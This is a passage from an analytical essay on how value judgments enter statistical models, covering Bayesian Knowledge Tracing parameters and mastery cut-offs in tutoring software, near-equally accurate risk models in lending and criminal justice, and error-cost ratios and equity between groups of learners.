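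The high slip rates that Doroudi and Brunskill obtained from gradual learners satisfy both the sum rule and the 0.5 rule. A ceiling of 0.1 would exclude those rates, but the students would still be learning gradually, so the fitting procedure would have to distort other parameters to match their answers.

A limit that changes a parameter also changes how much practice students do. The table gives the number of questions before the software declares mastery. It starts from the example with initial knowledge of 0.5, a guess rate of 0.2, a slip rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a cut-off of 0.95.

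| Parameters | Student who gets everything right | Student who gets only the first question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2 | 4 |
| Guess 0.3 | 3 | 5 |
| Slip 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| Guess 0.3 and slip 0.3 | 4 | 5 |
| Learning rate 0.3 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.3 means both students must answer one more question. Over a course of 500 skills, at a minute a question, that adds up to more than eight hours for each student. Raising the slip rate to 0.3 adds a question only for the student who made no mistakes. A right answer becomes weaker evidence of knowledge, because students with the skill are now expected to give fewer of them, but an early error also counts less against the student.

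Facts about the questions can show that a limit is wrong. On true-or-false questions, a student with no knowledge is right half the time. With a guess rate of 0.5 and the other values as before, mastery takes five right answers in a row, and one pure guesser in 32 would get the first five questions right. If the developer caps the guess rate at 0.3, mastery takes only three, and one guesser in eight would get the first three right. A cap of 0.3 would cause a similar problem with the Reading Tutor's speech recogniser, by crediting children with words they had misread.

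Shchepakin and colleagues try to avoid arbitrary ceilings by deriving limits from what the parameters are supposed to mean. They require that a right answer never lower the estimate of a student's knowledge, and that a wrong answer never raise it. The requirement for right answers leads back to Beck's rule about the sum. The requirement for wrong answers also covers the learning step, and it leads to a lower limit on initial knowledge:

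L₀ > (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

The right-hand side is the level that the estimate approaches when a student keeps answering wrongly. In the example above it is 0.11, well below the starting estimate of 0.5. But the values that *BEAGLE* borrows from earlier work (initial knowledge 0.10, learning rate 0.25, slip 0.05, guess 0.20) break the rule, because their limit is 0.27, which is above the starting estimate of 0.10. If a simulated learner gets the first question wrong, Bayes' theorem lowers the estimate from 0.10 to 0.01, but the learning step then raises it to 0.26, so the estimate is higher after the mistake than before it.

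Not everyone would call that an error, since a pupil who gets a question wrong and reads the correction may well know more than she did before, and the learning step exists to allow for this. Whether she does is a question about teaching, which researchers could test by comparing pupils who see corrections with pupils who don't. The rule that guess and slip must add up to less than 1 is better justified, because without it pupils who "know the skill" could be less likely to answer correctly than pupils who don't.

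### Priors and the assumption that practice works

A prior is a gentler way to guide the fit because it makes some values more likely at the start, but enough data can override it. Beck and Chang tried this with the Reading Tutor by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. For the guess rate, they added 19 right answers and 9 wrong ones from imaginary children who did not know the word, which gives a starting value of 0.68.

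Suppose the software could see which children did not know a word, and it marked 14 of 28 such children as correct. The data alone would give a guess rate of 0.50, but adding the imaginary answers raises the estimate to 33 out of 56, or 0.59. With 140 correct out of 280, the estimate would be 0.52, so the prior matters most for rare words. The strength of the prior is a separate choice. Ten times as many imaginary answers in the same proportions would give the same starting value, but it would take much more data to change it.

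Beck and Chang took these numbers partly from earlier fits and partly from their own knowledge of how children learn. They did not copy the earlier results exactly, because some were absurd. About 10% of words had learning rates so high that children would master them after one exposure, and children would never master another 10%.

They then fitted the model to the reading of 360 children, most of them aged six to eight, treating each of 3,532 words as a separate skill. Without the priors, the model implied that a child would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". With the priors, the figures were 24, 16 and 15.

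Predictions for new pupils barely improved. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 0.614 to 0.620. A company that compared only these scores might have thought the two versions nearly interchangeable, although one would keep a child practising "twist" for the rest of her time at school. Huang (2015) likewise argued that the usual measures of prediction miss properties that affect how well a tutoring system teaches.

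Evidence from outside the model gives a better reason to prefer the priors. Children should start out knowing common words better than rare ones. With the priors, a word's frequency in English text explained 16% of the variation in fitted initial knowledge, compared with 1% without them. That still leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the test was fair because Beck and Chang had not used word frequencies to choose the priors.

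They anticipated the objection that their numbers had no objective basis and that a developer should do without priors. They answered that leaving out a prior amounts to assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is hard to believe of a slip rate. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a model free of assumptions, but it doesn't show that the particular priors they chose were right.

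The prior on the learning rate, which made rates of around 0.1 the most likely, deserves more suspicion than the others. Without priors, 918 of the 3,532 words had learning rates of 0.002 or lower, and with priors none did. Many of the low values were surely mistakes, but if practice on some words taught children nothing, a prior like this would tend to hide it, especially where data were scarce. A school deciding whether to renew its contract for tutoring software would want to know whether practice works, while the company that sells the software has an obvious interest in assuming it does.

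### Near-equal models in lending and criminal justice

Even when a fitting procedure singles out one best scorecard for a lender or court, many others may be almost as good and still give some people different results.

Suppose a lender has two scorecards, one that relies mainly on time in the current job and another that relies mainly on income. It tests them on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 200 defaulted, and each scorecard classifies 850 correctly. They disagree on 120 people. For example, the job scorecard turns down a new graduate with a good salary whom the income scorecard approves. Exactly one scorecard is right in each of the 120 cases, and since their totals are equal, each must be right in 60. Because each scorecard misclassifies 150 people, they could have disagreed on as many as 300.

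In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured such disagreement in the prediction of repeat arrests, using the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected on COMPAS. They looked for simple linear models that were nearly as accurate as the best one. One was only 1% less accurate but gave more than 17% of people a different prediction. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of these models a developer chose.

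More data can sometimes show which model is more accurate. If the lender's two scorecards differed in accuracy by half a percentage point and classified 12% of people differently, the lender would need about 38,000 borrowers with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. It would then have to decide whether that difference mattered more than other merits, such as being easier to explain. The PSA's developers made this kind of decision when they rounded their weights to make scoring easier.

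Rudin's case for readable models also depends on many models predicting about equally well, because a developer can then often find a readable one among them. If only one model predicted well, it would probably be complicated, and a simple one would be less accurate. But a defendant can use the same fact to argue that a different table, just as readable and accurate, would have put him at a lower level.

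Two equally accurate models can also make different mistakes. Suppose the lender's job scorecard refuses 100 applicants who would have repaid and approves 50 who default, while the income scorecard wrongly refuses 70 and wrongly approves 80. Both make 150 mistakes, but a lender worried about losses would choose the job scorecard, and most applicants would prefer the income scorecard.

Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argued in 2022 that when several models are about equally accurate, a developer can look among them for one that treats groups more equally, with little or no loss of accuracy. They also argued that a lender that refuses someone whom an equally accurate model would have accepted cannot justify the refusal by accuracy alone. The lender could refer the 120 disputed applicants to a loan officer, but this would bring back the human discretion that Kleinberg and colleagues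 think is harder to check.

### Which choices are technical

Any two developers who agreed on the facts would see some of these choices the same way, but they might disagree about others because they had different views of students or borrowers.

| Choice | What could settle it | Could developers differ because they weigh mistakes differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting each student's answers or the class average | Mathematics, because the average discards information | No |
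| Requiring guess plus slip to be below 1 | What "knowing a skill" means | No |
| Ceiling on the guess rate | Evidence about the type of question | Yes, where that evidence is thin |
| Prior on the learning rate | More answers, or a trial of whether practice works | Yes, for skills with few answers |
| Choosing among near-equal models | Not accuracy alone | Yes, if the models make different mistakes or burden different people |

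Those who think value judgments enter only at the cut-off have the stronger argument about BKT's identifiability. Someone who relied on Beck and Chang's paper in 2008 to show that data could not determine the guess rate would have been wrong, and would have treated a poor fitting method as a matter of opinion. Their argument is weaker for the ceiling on the guess rate. A developer who is unsure whether students guess right 20% or 30% of the time, and who worries most about students moving on too early, has a reason to allow the higher figure. This has a similar effect to raising the cut-off, but the choice appears in the formula as if it were a fact about students.

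Readers can find some of the faults from a published formula alone. Anyone can calculate from *BEAGLE*'s four numbers that a wrong answer raises the estimate. But a reader could not tell from a published slip rate of 0.41 that students were learning gradually, or from a credit scorecard that a different scorecard would have approved her. For that, she would need the records that Selbst and Barocas ask developers to keep, including the alternatives they tried and why they rejected them.

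A few of those records would be easy to produce. If a developer caps the guess rate at 0.3 and a skill's fitted value is exactly 0.3, a higher value would probably have fit the data better. A school could ask how many skills have a parameter at its limit, and how many pupils would have needed more questions if the cap had been 0.4. A court could ask how many defendants would have received a different score from another table that predicted about as well.

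## What a cut-off says about the cost of errors

Under the cut-off rule, a mastery cut-off of 0.95 in tutoring software implies that moving a student on too early is 19 times as bad as giving her needless practice. Other cut-offs imply very different ratios, which the table shows for the case where the software's estimates are right.

| Mastery cut-off | Students at the cut-off who lack the skill | How many times worse moving on too early must be |
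|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (*BEAGLE*) | 30 in 100 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 20 in 100 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 10 in 100 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 5 in 100 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 2 in 100 | 49 |

Small changes to a cut-off near the top of the scale have a large effect on the error-cost ratio. Raising the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.98, for example, more than doubles the ratio.

### When the ratio follows from the cut-off

The calculation assumes that the estimates are calibrated. If only 80% of the students with an estimate of 0.95 know the skill, the software is moving students on at a true probability of 0.8, which fits a ratio of 4, even if its designers believe in 19. This is a realistic worry, because in Doroudi and Brunskill's simulations, BKT classified gradual learners as having mastered a skill too early. Calibration is also hard to check in a classroom, because teachers can only infer knowledge from students' answers.

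The calculation also assumes a single decision, like the doctor's choice to use a batch of vaccine or throw it away. A student's practice, however, can stop after any question, so each time the software chooses between moving her on and asking one more question before choosing again.

Suppose a student's estimate is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.1. There is a 5% chance that she lacks the skill, and if she does, another question has a 10% chance of teaching it to her, so the question has a 0.5% chance of preventing her from moving on too early. If the software will move her on afterwards whatever she answers, the question is worth asking only if moving on too early is more than 200 times as bad as spending a minute on a question. With a learning rate of 0.3, the threshold is 67 times. Both thresholds fall if the software uses her answer to decide what to do next, because a wrong answer would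 show that she may need more practice. But the right place to stop still depends on how fast students learn, which the 19-to-1 calculation ignores.

Estimates also move in jumps, so a range of cut-offs can have the same effect. In the example with a guess rate of 0.2 and a slip rate of 0.1, the student who gets everything right goes from 0.84 to 0.96 with her second answer. The student who misses the first question goes from 0.87 to 0.97 with his fourth. With any cut-off between 0.88 and 0.96, she stops after her second answer and he stops after his fourth, so the designer's ratio could be anything from 7 to 24 without affecting either student. A cut-off of 0.98 would give each of them one more question, as raising the guess rate to 0.3 did.

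### Where 0.95 came from

*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) traces the 0.95 cut-off to Corbett and Anderson's original work on knowledge tracing. Other developers have used 0.8, 0.9 or a separate cut-off for each topic. Researchers have mostly tried to justify 0.95 after the fact, by asking whether it makes students practise too much.

In 2017, Pelánek and Řihák simulated students so that they knew exactly when each one acquired a skill. They then looked for the cut-off at which the software declared mastery closest to that moment, according to Zhang and colleagues. The best values ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, depending on the skill.

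This apparent support for 0.95 still depends on a value judgment. Minimizing the gap treats a question too many as being just as bad as a question too few, which a teacher might well reject. The result also shows that the 19-to-1 reading can be misleading. Someone who weighs the two errors equally can end up with a cut-off of 0.95, because software that waits for good evidence has to ask several questions to get it.

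### Knowing enough and being sure enough

BKT assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. That may be reasonable for a narrow skill such as adding fractions with the same denominator, but developers often apply the model to broader topics that students learn by degrees. Pelánek argues in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria* that for these topics the 0.95 cut-off mixes up how much a student knows with how certain the estimate is.

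He proposes a model with several levels of knowledge and two cut-offs instead of BKT's one. The first sets the level that counts as mastery, and the second sets how probable it must be that the student has reached that level. Two teachers could agree that a 95% probability is enough and still disagree about whether a student who gets three in four questions right has mastered a topic.

Pelánek's example is a student who gives 19 answers and gets six wrong, all among the first 11. His model puts the probability of mastery at 26% after 10 answers and 97% after 19, when the student can move on. He also fitted BKT to simulated students of the same kind. The fitted slip rate was 0.31 with 15 answers per student and 0.07 with 50. If the BKT formula uses the parameters fitted to 15 answers per student, with a cut-off of 0.95, the student in the example passes after eight answers, only four of them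 right. With the parameters fitted to 50 answers per student and the same cut-off, the student passes after 13.

In Pelánek's simulation, BKT signalled mastery too early for nearly every student. The test favoured his own model, since he had used it to generate the simulated students. He doesn't expect his model to lead to very different decisions in real tutoring programs, and offers it mainly as a way of thinking about the choice.

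He suggests that developers could use something simpler, such as a running average that gives recent answers more weight. After tuning, such an average often agreed closely with his model. However, its cut-off is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how much knowledge the designer thought was enough. When he kept the required certainty at 95% and raised the required level of knowledge in two steps, the best cut-off for the average rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and then fell to 0.85, because the best weighting of recent answers changed too.

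### The price of extra practice

Hao Cen and colleagues estimated in 2007 that as much as 58% of students' practice in an unoptimized tutoring program could be needless. In their comparison, students using an optimized program spent less time learning than students using one with hand-set parameters. The optimized group did slightly worse on a test two weeks later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

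Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues provide much better evidence in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. They work for ALEKS, a McGraw Hill program that teaches mainly mathematics and chemistry. ALEKS gives a point for a right answer, or two if it directly follows another right answer, and usually takes off a point for a wrong one. In 2020, Doroudi showed that this rule is equivalent to a simplified form of BKT. Some topics have a high standard of five points, which students can reach with three right answers in a row, and others have a low standard of three points, which they can reach with two.

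From April 2023, the company randomly assigned the high standard to 5% of the topics that students started and the low standard to another 5%. Students who mastered a topic took an average of 7.4 actions (answers and requests for a worked solution) under the high standard and 5.4 under the low one. The average time on a topic, including unsuccessful attempts, was 6.6 minutes under the high standard and 5.1 minutes under the low one.

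The program later tested students on randomly chosen topics they had mastered. After several weeks they got about 60% right, and the high standard raised this by less than two percentage points. The benefit was larger for students whose first answer on a topic was wrong. It was more than four points early on but shrank with time.

In these results, the high standard takes about 150 extra minutes over 100 topics and leaves a student able to answer perhaps two more of them some weeks later. That is roughly 75 minutes for each extra topic remembered, although a topic takes only about five minutes to study under the low standard. The true figure may be higher, because the comparison leaves out some weaker students who never passed the high standard. Whether a remembered topic is worth 75 minutes is a value judgment, but it is much easier to discuss than whether one mistake is 19 times as bad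 as another. Matayoshi and colleagues suggest using the high standard less often and saving it for topics that students tend to forget.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that 0.98 may be a better cut-off and that much of what Cen and colleagues counted as needless practice may be useful after all. They studied 543 users of Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor with users in seven African countries. Each Rori lesson has ten questions on one skill. Students who finished a lesson with a BKT estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the questions right in the next lesson on the same topic, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98.

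That 14-point gap shrank to about four points when the researchers allowed for differences between students and between exercises. By the same method, students between 0.95, the usual cut-off, and 0.98 did no better than students between 0.90 and 0.95.

Even the four points can't show where the cut-off should be. Rori had no mastery rule, and the study covered only lessons in which students answered at least eight of the ten questions, so students who finished above 0.98 had practised about as much as everyone else but answered better. A higher cut-off would give more questions to a student who had reached 0.96, and the study didn't compare such students with and without the extra questions. Some students may also have done well in both lessons because they had just covered the topic at school. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove causation and call for studies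 that could.

The ALEKS experiment does not refute their idea, because it measured whether students remembered a topic, not whether knowing it well helped them learn the next one. A trial could settle the second question by randomly assigning students to stop at 0.95 or 0.98. If the higher cut-off produced four more right answers in every hundred, a school would still have to decide whether they were worth the extra time.

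### What "high risk" means

Courts and prisons often convert risk scores into categories. The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to create a risk tool for federal prisons and to review and publish it every year, according to the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency. The tool, PATTERN, assigns points for a prisoner's characteristics and classifies their risk of reoffending after release as minimum, low, medium or high. The cut-off between low and medium matters most, because prisoners normally have to be below it to leave early using credits earned in prison programmes.

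The points have changed several times. The Department of Justice released the first version in July 2019 and asked the public to comment. *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2020) describes the changes the department made in response, along with technical corrections and revised points. According to the National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the National Institute of Justice reported discrepancies in some of the data behind the tool in January 2021, and consultants and prison bureau staff then corrected them.

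Corrections like these can change someone's label without anyone moving a cut-off. Suppose the medium level starts at 30 points and a correction adds two points for a common type of conviction. A man with such a conviction and 29 points goes up to 31 and loses the chance to use his credits, although his record hasn't changed.

The reviews judged PATTERN highly accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.79. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also found the tool highly predictive. But the area under the curve measures only how well the scores rank people. It would be the same whether the medium level started at 20 points or 50, so it can't justify a particular cut-off. Calibration matters more for that purpose. A later review by the National Institute of Justice found that the general version overpredicts reoffending by Black,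 Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white ones, so a single cut-off implies different error-cost ratios for different groups.

To judge a label, an overseer needs to know what share of the people who receive it go on to the outcome. The share varies enormously between tools:

- In a validation study of COMPAS, the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month, according to Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*.
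- Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, built a model that flagged likely killers in Philadelphia. Prosecutors charged about 7% of the flagged group with murder or attempted murder within two years.
- Philadelphia's later tool for people on probation and parole predicted serious crimes more broadly. Prosecutors charged about 38% of its high-risk group with one within two years.

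In all three cases, most people with the label did not have the predicted outcome. That doesn't make the labels wrong, because "high" here means high compared with other people, and a 7% risk of a murder charge was about seven times the average for people under supervision in the city. But a judge could easily take "high" to mean "more likely than not".

### Asking officials for a ratio

Philadelphia is unusual because its officials had to weigh the two kinds of error numerically. The city's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people, as many as 200 per officer. In 2005 it asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to predict which of them would commit murder, so that it could give those people more attention.

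Berk and colleagues asked the department's administrators how bad it would be to miss a future killer compared with wrongly flagging someone. The administrators were not very troubled by wrong flags, because these mainly led to extra supervision and services, which might be a good idea anyway. When pressed for a figure, the administrators broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a wrong flag.

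The researchers first tried logistic regression, the method behind most scorecards. Among 30,000 people, 322 of whom had faced charges, it flagged two and was wrong about one of them. They concluded that the method was useless and built a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Nobody could follow such a model by hand. But the regression probably failed so badly because of its cut-off. Standard software flags people whose risk is above 50%, which treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, and hardly anyone has a 50% risk of a murder charge. The administrators' ratio would have put the cut-off at 1/11, or 9%. The regression was therefore not fairly tested, though the random forest might still have predicted better.

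The researchers adjusted the forest until it made about ten false alarms for every miss. It ended up with 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, and the administrators raised no objection to the results for any ratio between 7 and 12. But they hadn't settled whether the ratio measured how many errors of each kind the forest made or how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off rule puts the borderline at a 9% risk. The flagged group had an *average* risk of 7%, so if the model ranked people sensibly, those at the borderline had an even lower risk. By the cut-off rule, the department was therefore treating a missed killer as more than 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

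*The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009) later used a ratio of about 20 to 1 to predict who would commit or fall victim to a homicide or attempted homicide. For the tool that predicted serious crimes more broadly, the Philadelphia department again began with 10 to 1, but the model labelled far more people high risk than officers could supervise closely. The department's leaders worked out that they could closely supervise about 15% of their caseload, and the final ratio was 2.6 to 1.

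A larger budget would have produced a number higher than 2.6, so the figure shouldn't be read as the department's considered view of how bad a missed robbery or rape is. Geoffrey Barnes, one of the researchers, told the National Institute of Justice that the agency's leaders had to choose the balance of errors because they had to live with the consequences. People on probation also live with the consequences, but in the process Barnes describes, officials and researchers made the choice together.

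### Asking the public about jail

The law professors Stevenson and Mayson asked members of the public a similar question. American law allows a court to jail someone before trial if the gain in public safety outweighs the loss of liberty, but it provides no method for comparing the two. The researchers asked people to imagine suffering both harms themselves, with questions such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary.

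The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The medians were similar across race, gender and social class. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the two professors' article in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had, and that their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

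By this standard, jailing people for a month is justified only if it prevents, on average, one serious assault for each person jailed. The people COMPAS rates as highest risk fall far short of this. If they have a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month, a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offence that would have led to an arrest. Many offences never lead to an arrest, but even if only one violent offence in five did, the court would still have to jail eight people to prevent one offence.

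| Whose judgment | Harms compared | Error-cost ratio | Risk needed before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk's second homicide study | Missed homicide or victim against a false alarm | 20 | 5% |
| Philadelphia administrators, murder | Missed killer against a false alarm | 10 | 9% |
| Philadelphia leaders, serious crime | Missed serious offender against a false alarm | 2.6 | 28% |
| Median survey respondent | Aggravated assault against a month in jail | None, because the harms are equal | 100% |

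The last row needs a different calculation because jail harms everyone sent there, including people who would have committed an assault. If the month in jail is as bad as the assault, jailing someone has no net benefit even when the court's prediction is right.

Part of the spread comes from the intervention, since closer supervision is much milder than jail. The rest depends on whose losses people count. The Philadelphia administrators thought mainly about the cost of services, while the survey asked respondents to imagine being in jail themselves. A median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, and hypothetical answers may not match what people would really choose.

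Critics can also object that an arrested person and a victim don't deserve equal concern. Stevenson and Mayson reply that the law presumes the arrested person innocent, though they admit the intuition is strong and leave the conflict unresolved. On their medians, a court that jails the highest COMPAS group for a month to prevent serious assaults has to count a detainee's suffering at about a fortieth of a victim's, and a judge may act on that ratio even if unwilling to state it in court.

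### What choosing a cut-off leaves undecided

Philadelphia officials could not choose the ratio separately from decisions about which crimes and which period mattered. Researchers did the statistics, officials supplied the ratio, and outsiders can now dispute it, as should happen if values belong only at the cut-off. But adding burglary to the list of serious crimes, or following people for five years instead of two, would have enlarged the group of real offenders. Because the department could still have supervised only 15% of its caseload closely, it would have had to accept more misses.

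The researchers built the ratio into the model when they fitted it, by changing how often the trees drew on the records of people who had faced charges, so a new ratio meant growing a new forest. A points table is easier to adjust, because officials can move the cut-off without changing the points. The people who fill in a release matrix for the PSA can do something similar, although they can't change the bands that turn points into scores.

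Tutoring software also lets a school change the cut-off without refitting the model, but this gives the school only limited control over when students move on. Suppose a school board decides that moving students on too early is 19 times as bad as needless practice, and so sets the cut-off at 0.95. Pelánek's student would still stop after either eight or thirteen questions, depending on how many answers per student the developer used to fit the model.

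## One set of numbers for people who differ

A mastery cut-off of 0.95 means the same thing for every student only if the parameters behind the estimate suit them all equally well. A school board that sets the cut-off probably expects that consistency, but developers usually fit one learning rate, one guess rate and one slip rate per skill to all students together. A rate can then be right on average but too high for some students and too low for others. Whether using a single rate is a neutral choice depends on which students the errors affect and how much harm they do.

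### An average learning rate

Corbett and Anderson noticed the problem when they introduced knowledge tracing in 1994. Their model underestimated students who made few mistakes, so those students got more practice than they needed. It overestimated students who made many mistakes, so they got too little practice and did worse on the test than the model predicted.

Doroudi and Brunskill measured the effect with simulated students who learned exactly as BKT assumes. None knew the skill at the start, and all had a guess rate and a slip rate of 0.2. Slow learners had a learning rate of 0.05 and fast learners 0.3. Fitting BKT to 200 students from an even mix of the two gave a learning rate of 0.096.

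The table follows a student who gets every question right. It compares the estimate from the shared parameters with the true probability that a student with this record knows the skill.

| Right answers in a row | Shared estimate | True probability, slow learner | True probability, fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 66% | 22% | 74% |
| 3 | 89% | 55% | 94% |
| 4 | 97% | 84% | 99% |

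Practice stops after the fourth answer for both students, although a slow learner with this record still has a 16% chance of not knowing the skill. Most slow learners make mistakes and practise for longer, so their overall failure rate is below 16%. When Doroudi and Brunskill ran the software on 5,000 students of each kind, 5.5% of slow learners and 0.3% of fast learners moved on without the skill. The average is 2.9%, well below the 5% that the cut-off allows, so a developer who checked only the average would have found nothing wrong.

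Small gaps between learners can add up over a course. If a slow learner has a 94.5% chance of learning each skill, and the skills are independent, the chance of learning all 20 skills in a unit is about 32%. A fast learner's chance of learning all 20 is 94%.

If a school gave every student the same number of questions, it would have to set about 58 each to get the gap between the groups as small as BKT did, and around 46 of those would be unnecessary on average. With BKT, students who learned the skill did only about five unnecessary questions, whether they were fast or slow.

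Simple rules have the same weakness. Under a rule that stops practice after three right answers in a row, which the ASSISTments platform has used, 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast learners moved on without the skill. Requiring five in a row cut both figures below 0.5% but doubled the unnecessary practice. Khan Academy found a similar pattern among real students, even with a rule of ten in a row. Those who had taken longer to reach ten were more likely to get the next question wrong.

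A developer can also fit separate parameters for each group. In the simulation, this reduced the failure rate of slow learners to 3.0%. It cut the unnecessary practice of fast learners from 5.1 questions to 3.3 but raised their failure rate to 2.0%, because the extra practice they did under the shared learning rate had made them less likely to move on too early.

### When separate parameters don't help

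Separate parameters work in that simulation because BKT describes the students correctly. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated the gradual learners described earlier, whose chance of a right answer rises a little with each question. With shared parameters, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering correctly when the software declared mastery, and fast learners had a 60% chance. With separate parameters, the figures were 45% and 56%. The gap stayed at 11 points because it came from BKT's assumption that students either know a skill or don't.

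A different readable formula, the additive factor model, almost closed the gap. It gives each student an ability θ and a learning rate γ, and predicts the answer to question number i:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

The researchers re-estimated both numbers for each student after every answer and stopped practice when the predicted chance of success had stayed at 95% or above for three questions. Slow and fast learners both finished at about 96%.

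Some students need far more practice than others to reach the same level of knowledge. With the simulation's average ability of −2, a fast learner (γ = 0.1) needs about 49 questions to reach a 95% chance of success, and a slow learner (γ = 0.05) needs about 99. Under the additive factor model, nearly all the students whose learning followed BKT's assumptions learned the skill, but slow learners did 19 unnecessary questions and fast learners did ten.

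### Equal knowledge or no wasted time

Doroudi and Brunskill call their definition of equity a value judgment. They consider an outcome equitable if students from different groups reach the same level of knowledge, however long it takes, and treat wasted practice as a secondary concern. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, instead consider a tutoring system equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the fewest possible questions. They base this on two principles from medical ethics, doing good and avoiding harm, and count needless exercises as a harm.

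Doroudi and Brunskill acknowledge that no real system can meet this standard, because it would have to know how each student learns before the first question. They propose a version of BKT that estimates a student's parameters during the course. It starts with several candidate sets of parameters and gives more weight to those that fit the student's answers. Suppose the software starts with a 50% probability that a new student is one of their fast learners and a 50% probability that the student is one of their slow ones. Two right answers in a row raise the probability that the student is fast to 62%, and four raise it to 82%. The software assumes that a student learns every skill at the same rate, so its estimates from the first skills help with later ones.

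The researchers tested this on 400 simulated students who had 20 skills to learn, with a cut-off of 0.95.

| Learning rate the software uses | Slow learners: skills learned | Slow learners: questions | Fast learners: skills learned | Fast learners: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rate for everyone | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Fast rate for everyone | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| One fitted rate for everyone | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
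| Rate adapted to each student | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

The adaptive version gave both groups the same result, and fast learners answered 50 fewer questions than with the single fitted rate. Because there was only one skill to learn, it had too little information to do better.

The table also shows why a single fitted rate isn't neutral. Two developers could accept every figure in it and still choose different rates. One who worried mainly about slow learners might use the slow rate for everyone, which would teach slow learners 3% more of the skills but give each fast learner 14 more questions. Under the definition that Tschiatschek and colleagues propose, one system ranks above another only if both teach the same number of skills and no student needs more questions, so neither developer's choice ranks above the other.

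The fitted rate also depends on the mix of students in the data. If nearly all were fast learners, the rate would be close to 0.3, and slow learners would do about as badly as in the second row of the table. Ordinary fitting gives every answer equal weight, so a small group has little influence on the parameters.

### Accurate predictions and unequal teaching

Auditors often test a model for bias by comparing how well it predicts the answers of different groups. Tschiatschek and colleagues showed that a model can pass this test even when one group learns much less than another. They simulated two groups and found a single set of BKT parameters that predicted both about equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.672 for one and 0.673 for the other. With those parameters and a cut-off of 0.95, the first group learned 29% of the skills and the second learned 75%.

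When each group had its own true parameters, the predictions looked unfair, with an area under the curve of 0.739 for the first group and 0.671 for the second. But both groups learned 96% of the skills. An auditor who required equal predictive accuracy would have chosen the parameters that failed both groups.

The area under the curve measures only ranking, so it can miss absurd parameters. The set that looked fair had a learning rate of 0.65, a guess rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.4 and no initial knowledge. With these values, the BKT formula gives a student who gets the first six questions wrong a 0.956 probability of knowing the skill, and the software declares mastery. Anyone with the published parameters and a calculator could have discovered this, which counts in favour of readable formulas.

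### Tests on real groups of students

This weakness limits what the most reassuring study of BKT can show. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, examined 5,856 students in one American school district who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor. The area under the curve was 0.782 overall, between 0.769 and 0.790 for groups defined by one characteristic (such as race, gender, poverty, special needs or still learning English), and between 0.767 and 0.799 for groups that combined two. They did not test whether students in each group knew the skills the software marked as mastered. MATHia's developers had also spent more than two decades adjusting its content to suit BKT, so BKT might do worse in other programs.

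Stinar, Lee and colleagues, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, came closer to the problem of averaging. They studied 8,549 MATHia students and classed the quarter with the lowest predicted reading scores as emerging readers. In the first of two school years, emerging readers had a success rate of 68.7% on their first answers, and BKT predicted 70.8%. The other students had a success rate of 77.6%, and BKT predicted 75.2%. The model slightly overestimated the weaker group's success and slightly underestimated the stronger group's, as Corbett and Anderson had found. In the second year the errors were in the same directions but smaller.

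Averages across skills hid larger differences. For a skill involving exponents, the predicted mastery rate was 26 percentage points lower for emerging readers, while for one on geometric transformations it was less than one point lower. The model could still be right, because emerging readers may have done worse on exponents. But if they failed because they couldn't follow the wording, more practice with exponents is the wrong remedy. Stinar and colleagues suggest treating reading as a separate skill in the model. They also tried reweighting the data, a standard way of reducing bias, but it made almost no difference.

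Barrett, Day and Gal (2024), in *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, found bias by gender and by whether students received income support. They thought the slip parameter was the likely cause, because it ignores how quickly a student answers. A version of the model that took speed into account was fairer and predicted just as well.

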